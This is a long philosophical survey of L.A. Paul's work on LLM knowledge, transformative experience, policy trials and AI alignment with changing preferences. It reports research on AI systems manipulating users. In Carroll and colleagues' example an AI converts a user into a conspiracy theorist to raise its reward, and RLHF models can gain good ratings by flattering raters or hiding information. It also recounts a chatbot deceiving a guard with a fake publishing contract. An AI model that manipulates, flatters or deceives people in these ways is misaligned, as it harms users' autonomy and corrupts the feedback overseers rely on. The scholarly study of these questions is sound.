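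Experiments of this kind have also succeeded with the grammar of ordinary language. In one that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. In another experiment, researchers trained models on text that always had the verb next to its subject, and the models still matched them correctly in new sentences with many words in between. So a model that learns to predict text can recover and use hidden structure in language as well as in Othello, but Yildirim and Paul were asking about the physical world.

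Results are mixed on what language models know about the physical world. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff asked LLMs to estimate how much various pulley systems multiply a pulling force, and to ignore parts that make no difference. They conclude that the LLMs have latent world models. *Can Language Models Really Understand?*, from Neuroscience News, describes an MIT study in which models gave accurate driving directions, but the city maps implied by those directions contained impossible streets, and the models performed poorly after unexpected changes. One of the study's measures checks whether a model treats two routes to the same junction alike, since the same turns are available there whichever route the driver took.

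The driving result fits Yildirim and Paul's trade-off well. The models had learned enough about the city for their usual task but failed when the task changed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* contains a similar middle view, that current models show substantial functional understanding within bounded domains but lack bodies, a stable internal state and the ability to keep learning from experience.

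### The objection that LLMs know nothing

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, think it is a mistake even to ask how much worldly knowledge LLMs have. They compare LLMs to maps and abacuses, which people also built for their own purposes. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus is not good at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. Goddu and colleagues think that an LLM likewise has no tasks of its own, and that its answers are true and relevant only by its users' standards.

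Goddu and colleagues also deny that prediction can lead to causal understanding. Someone watching coloured lights on a wall repeat the sequence green, yellow, red can predict that green follows red without knowing that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the sequence. They cite evidence that children acquire the idea of a cause from their own and other people's purposeful actions. They object that psychologists already use "instrumental" for what an animal learns from the results of its actions, as when a rat finds that pressing a lever brings food, and they don't think guessing the next word is an ability of that kind.

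Yildirim and Paul replied in the same journal that year, under the title "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". In their original article, they define worldly knowledge as requiring a subject that uses a world model, and a map cannot use itself. The Othello network is more than a map because it does use the board position it has worked out, since its predictions change when researchers change that position. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a thermostat uses the temperature in the same sense, and that nothing matters to the network. Their objection would then depend on the claim that knowledge requires purposes of one's own, which needs a separate argument. Pointing out that people made LLMs to serve human interests would not be enough, because farmers also bred sheepdogs to serve human interests, and sheepdogs know where the sheep are.

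The traffic-light example is convincing for someone who has seen only the lights. But an LLM's training text also includes reports of what people did and what happened next, such as repair manuals and accounts of experiments. A reader who has never cut the power can learn from these that doing so stops the lights. It is harder to say whether anyone could understand such reports without ever having acted. The evidence from child development suggests that humans first learn about causes by acting, but it does not rule out other ways to learn about them.

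Besides training LLMs to predict text, developers train them with rewards for some outputs over others. Many models can also now run the code they write and check whether it works. This kind of learning is closer to the rat and its lever, although the developers decide what to reward.

### The view that LLMs are full cognitive agents

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. This is the opposite of Goddu and colleagues' position and goes much further than Yildirim and Paul's. They start with what they take to be simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then infer the other mental states an agent would need to do such things.

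Cappelen and Dever argue that "LLMs predict text" does not imply "LLMs just predict text". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but not just a basketball player, and a van Gogh painting is both pigment in oil and a work of art. Millière and Buckner make the related point that the goal used to train an LLM does not fully describe what the trained system does. The same reasoning counts against Goddu and colleagues, who conclude that LLMs are nothing more than models because they are models.

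Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating a model's mistakes as proof that it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. The warning is fair, but Yildirim and Paul's test does not depend on that inference. GPT-4's wrong answer about the sphere matters because it casts doubt on how GPT-4 reached the right answer about the ball.

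Yildirim and Paul also differ from Cappelen and Dever over what would count as evidence. Yildirim and Paul need to know what happens inside a network, because they think worldly knowledge requires a world model. Cappelen and Dever deny that researchers can discover an LLM's mental states by studying its mechanisms, so their argument depends heavily on their opening observations. But a sceptic will grant only that ChatGPT produced the right words in response to the question about France, not that it understood the question.

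### Knowledge in animals and machines

Philosophers commonly hold that a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and the belief is justified. Yildirim and Paul take this account to describe worldly knowledge. Their preprint's definition of instrumental knowledge still requires truth, but it mentions abilities instead of belief and justification. Under this definition, an LLM can have instrumental knowledge whether or not it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever don't need a separate category of knowledge for LLMs, because they argue that LLMs have beliefs justified by evidence.

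In an October 2024 lecture to neuroscientists, *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, Paul (2024) suggested that an LLM can be thought of as realising a certain type of mind, along with a certain type of knowledge. This went further than the preprint, which had credited LLMs with knowledge but not with minds. She also discussed how people can infer that such knowledge exists and how it relates to ordinary human knowledge.

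Her paper *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* (listed as "Instrumental knowledge in animals and machines" while forthcoming) followed in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. It contains a taxonomy of knowledge that runs from *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, to human beings, and a new concept of knowledge for LLMs. Animals are a useful comparison because human beings have both needs of their own and a wide range of abilities, and other knowers may not have both. A worm needs food and acts to get it but can do little else, while an LLM can do a great deal but it is not clear that it needs anything. The worm therefore fits Goddu and colleagues' criteria for knowledge better than the LLM does, and the LLM better fits a definition based on abilities.

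In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas, Paul and colleagues compared how people and algorithms worked out which of several figures they controlled in simple video games. Players had to do this before they could play well. People did it almost as efficiently as possible. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which can master much more complex games, were far less efficient. These algorithms are not LLMs, but they do learn by trial and error from the results of their own actions, as Goddu and colleagues say a knower must, and they were still slow to find their own figure.

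## When a policy or an AI system changes the people who judge it

Paul's argument about parenthood concerns people choosing for themselves. Governments also make choices that change what people care about, but for many people at once and usually with more data than a couple deciding whether to have a child. Paul has written about such choices with a sociologist, a legal scholar and an economist.

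Suppose a government is considering a compulsory year of national service for eighteen-year-olds. It first runs a trial with 2,000 of them, using a lottery to send half into service while the other half carry on as before. At the start, 30% of each group think everyone should serve. A year later, 80% of those who served think so, while support among those who did not is still 30%.

### What a trial can show

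Nobody can observe the same teenager both serving and staying at home, so researchers compare groups. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, so the 50-percentage-point gap between them at the end is an estimate of the average effect of a year's service. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy (2018) argue that researchers can estimate this effect and still not know how the treatment produced it.

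The trial's figures would be the same whether the policy gave the teenagers what they already wanted or changed what they want. The teenagers may always have wanted to belong to something and be useful, and found out that service offers this. Or service may have given them new values, which they now use to judge it.

Paul and Healy imagine a trial in which a laboratory vampire bites half of a group of undergraduates. Everyone bitten reports a richer life and no wish to go back. Readers can tell that the bite replaced the students' preferences only because they already know what vampire bites do, and researchers running a real trial don't have that kind of knowledge about their treatment. Comparing people's answers before and after a treatment assumes that their underlying preferences stay the same. Without that assumption, Paul and Healy think, the trial resembles one in which an assistant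 replaces the participants with strangers before the second questionnaire. They don't think asking participants why they changed would solve this, because people rationalise and often don't know the reason.

The trial still shows that service causes approval, and it can measure injuries and later wages. Paul and Healy say there is "no principled empirical way" to distinguish revealed preferences from replaced ones, which seems too strong for a case like national service. Researchers could ask the teenagers before the lottery what they want from the next few years, and check afterwards who got it. If most of those who now approve wanted friends and made some, that is evidence that service met existing wishes. If teenagers who wanted above all to be left alone now praise discipline, their values have probably changed. Paul and Healy could answer that the researchers would have to interpret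 the data, but most social science involves some interpretation.

### Policies that produce their own approval

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is known for defending nudges, policies that steer people's choices without removing any options, such as automatic enrolment in a pension. His test for a good nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, trace the test to the liberal political tradition, because it gives authority to the people whose lives are at stake. Those people may also know best how their lives are going.

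The test works well when people know what they want and need help getting it, or when they want to stop smoking but lack the self-control. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) also describes cases where the test gives no single answer, because people would be content with either of two nudges or because the nudge shapes the preferences they judge it by. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an example in which a woman's default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the default were an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would prefer that one.

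Paul and Sunstein extended this to life-changing experiences in a 2019 working paper, "As Judged by Themselves". National service shows the difficulty. If the government adopts it, four in five of those who serve will approve, but if it doesn't, seven in ten of the same age group will oppose introducing it. Either way, most of the people affected will say the government chose correctly.

The test can still rule out some policies. If only 20% of those who had served approved of service, both groups would oppose it. Paul and Sunstein (2025) suggest in the published *As Judged by Themselves* that when each group favours what it got, a direct measure of welfare might decide between the options, though they see serious questions about whether the goods involved can be compared. Service might bring closer friendships but take away a year of study. Somebody has to decide how much study those friendships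 are worth, and people who have served may well weigh the two differently from people who haven't.

### Outcomes missing from the list

In "Real World Problems" (2018), Paul and the economist John Quiggin discuss decisions whose possible outcomes nobody can list in full, although the expected-utility formula needs such a list. Officials planning national service might list its cost, the injuries, and the effects on wages and public opinion, but not think of a political party founded ten years later by people who met in the same barracks. An outcome missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, just as if it were impossible.

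Pettigrew's method of assigning probabilities to unknown values helps less here than it does with parenthood. Officials could add a line for "something else", but they would have little evidence about how likely it is or how good. Their best evidence might be how often similar policies surprised people, and whether the surprises were welcome. The trial doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it shows what happens to 1,000 people who serve and then go home to a country where hardly anybody else has, and a country where everyone has served may be quite different.

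### Paul's remarks on AI and values

Paul has said much less about AI and values than about AI and knowledge. Yildirim and Paul's 2023 preprint mentions that AI systems could undergo "unexpected value change", such as the higher-order value change that Paul's 2014 book describes in people. They say this raises questions about how sure anyone can be that an AI's values will stay aligned with human ones. They give the idea only one sentence and don't explain how such a change would happen. Paul thinks new experiences often cause it in people, but an AI system might not need experiences for something similar to happen, since further training can also change what it tends to pursue.

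The preprint makes a more developed proposal about safety, which is to build AI systems with explicit world models. Engineers have no high-level way to directly program the behaviour of neural networks such as LLMs. With an explicit world model they could, because its parts correspond to things in the world and people can read them. Suppose a household robot's world model has separate entries for the stove, the kitchen and each member of the family. An engineer could then write a rule that the stove stays off while a child is alone in the kitchen, and check the robot's plans against it. Yildirim and Paul suggest several ways to build such systems, including combining LLMs with separate world models.

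This would help most with values that people can state in terms of objects and events. A rule against manipulating someone is harder to write, because the same words can be manipulation in one conversation and good advice in another. If a system's values changed, a fixed rule would limit what it does, but only in situations the engineer had foreseen.

In the 2025 interview with Ferriss, Paul named AI as one of the areas where philosophy has important applications. She talked about designing machines that respect human values even if they don't share them, and said this is difficult during scientific and conceptual revolutions, when "we don't know what's coming down the pike". She called these changes transformative. Neither the preprint nor the interview discusses superintelligence or the risk of human extinction.

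### An AI that can change what people want

Yildirim and Paul worry about changes in an AI's values. Alignment researchers also have to deal with changes in its users' values, and the AI may cause some of these changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that the usual methods represent what people want with a single, fixed reward function. A reward function gives each action a score, and training pushes the system towards actions with high total scores.

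Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can affect which θ comes next. One obvious aim is to satisfy people at each moment by the preferences they have at that moment:

total reward = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Here aₜ is the AI's action at step t and R(θₜ, aₜ) is the score the person would give it at the time. (The full version also includes the state of the world.)

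In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. The total is back to zero after two steps and reaches +100 after three, so an AI trained over three or more steps does better by showing Bob conspiracy theories than by leaving him alone, and will convert him. It needs no hostile intention, because changing Bob is the easiest way to earn a high score. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this kind of incentive.

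Using only Bob's original preferences solves the problem if he starts out sensible. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will bring him back if he starts to doubt. Relying on original preferences can also lead people into lives they will hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an AI that serves this ambition pushes him to become one. He turns out to be miserable as a poet, but the AI keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted this.

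Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which gives authority to different preferences.

| Notion of alignment | Preferences that count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock people into their early views |
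| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often leaves the AI with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those of the present step, ignoring the future | Makes the AI less capable and still allows clickbait |
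| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

All eight notions either allow influence that people would object to or make the AI too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the AI act only if no version of the person would have preferred it to do nothing. That protects Bob, but an AI following it could do little for anyone whose possible selves disagree. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would in practice.

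The final-reward notion is like asking people whether they approve of national service after they have completed it. Carroll and colleagues compare this notion to the standard way of training LLMs with human feedback, in which people read a model's answers and say which they prefer. A model can get a good rating by answering well, but also by flattering these people or hiding information from them.

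Carroll and colleagues' results also support a version of Paul and Healy's point. Carroll and colleagues note that all of Bob's numbers could fit a different story, in which the AI's influence looks desirable. A good teacher's pupil may also start out disliking the lessons and end up loving them. The numbers aren't enough to tell which kind of influence it was. Carroll and colleagues cite Paul and Sunstein's 2019 paper on this question, though their model doesn't depend on it. They also assume that the AI knows exactly what every version of the person would want. Paul's prospective parents lack this knowledge, but Bob's case shows that the conflict between earlier and later preferences would remain even if they had it.

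### How much moral choices shift anyway

People's answers also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. Each session contained 60 of these choices. Six came up twice in every session, with the order of the details and the patients' positions shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

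On average, participants departed from their usual answer to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were least consistent on the hardest questions, where several considerations favoured each patient. Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict each person's choices. They split the participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers and the stability of the decision rule that best fitted each session. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. Predictions for the less stable group also tended to get worse over time.

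Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should probably follow their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which had happened, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

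This result is useful as a baseline, but it is not evidence about transformative experience, because filling in questionnaires for two weeks does not make anyone a different person. If a fifth of answers to a hard question change without any outside influence, a similar amount of change among an AI system's users would not show that the system caused it.

### Two papers from 2026 that cite Paul

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) takes the word "opting" from Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for facing a life-changing and irrevocable choice as one's own. Ji argues that AI systems can make people feel that they are choosing in this way when a ranking or a recommendation has already narrowed what they consider. In one of Ji's cases, a chatbot spent months praising the poems of a security guard in Guangdong. It promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan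 advance and named a place to sign it, but no one came. The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office.

The guard's case is one of plain deception, and we don't need Paul's argument to explain what went wrong. Ji's account of prediction does depend on her argument. A system may estimate a student's chances of getting into a course and finding a job afterwards, but Ji argues that these estimates cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who lives that future. Ji therefore wants AI systems to state the limits of what they can know about such choices. The paper's other proposals, such as giving people a way back when a recommended path fails, depend more on ideas about how institutions help people form ambitions.

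Ji's claim needs the same qualification as Paul's, because a system with records of thousands of similar students might predict quite well how satisfied this student would be. As with parenthood, the prediction would not settle how much the student's future preferences should count.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use mathematics and simulation to study a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They assume that some set of values would serve people best in current conditions, and that this set moves as conditions change. Users learn from their surroundings and follow it. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values, which is always slightly out of date, and pulls the user back towards it. For a single user in steadily changing conditions, the gap between the user's values and the best ones settles at

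gap = v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

where v is the speed of change, α the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which it updates its record and w the speed at which the user learns. With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05) the gap is 0.08. With no assistant it would be 0.04, and with an assistant that updated five times as fast it would be 0.048. In simulations of a large, sudden change, users with a strong pull stayed far from the best values. They also kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them.

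Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul's 2014 book only to support the view that AI should not freeze people's values, since this might prevent transformative experiences. But Paul thinks it is just as rational to decline such an experience as to choose it, so the book doesn't show that freezing values is wrong. Their model also avoids Paul's problem by measuring everyone against an assumed best set of values. In the model, a person who rejects a bad social norm counts as worse off, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society is sometimes a moral duty.

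### From one person to a society

Several of these writers readily extend their claims from persons to groups. Paul and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021), hold that transformative experience limits planning by groups as well as by individuals. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could describe the combined preferences of a society, and Ji writes throughout of "persons and groups". The comparison is partly apt, because a country that has never had national service has no past experience of it to draw on, and its majority opinion can reverse as completely as a new parent's priorities.

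On the other side, Paul's argument starts from what an experience is like for the person who has it, and Belgium has no experiences of its own. Individual Belgians do, and their experiences differ. Some may have served in another country's army and can describe it to neighbours who knew them before they went. A government can also start with one region, watch what happens and stop. It doesn't have to imagine what living with the result would be like, and many of its reasons, such as fairness or defence, are of the kind that Paul exempts from the argument.

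So the part of the argument about not knowing what an experience will be like applies poorly to the government's decision. Each eighteen-year-old may be unable to imagine a year of service, but the government can decide without imagining it. The part about changing values applies much better, as the figures of 80% and 30% show, and the problem gets harder to deal with over time. Sixty years after the policy begins, nearly every voter will have served or grown up expecting to. Births and deaths will have slowly replaced the original voters, much as the assistant in Paul and Healy's imaginary trial replaced the participants through a side door. This doesn't necessarily wrong anyone, since every generation grows up with values its grandparents didn't choose, but it makes the voters' eventual approval weak evidence that the policy was a good idea.

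When a policy or an AI system changes the people who judge it, the best way to check their approval is to compare it with the views of people it has not affected. A country with national service can compare itself with neighbours that never adopted it. If most people in most countries came to rely on similar AI assistants within a few years, few outsiders would be left for such a comparison.
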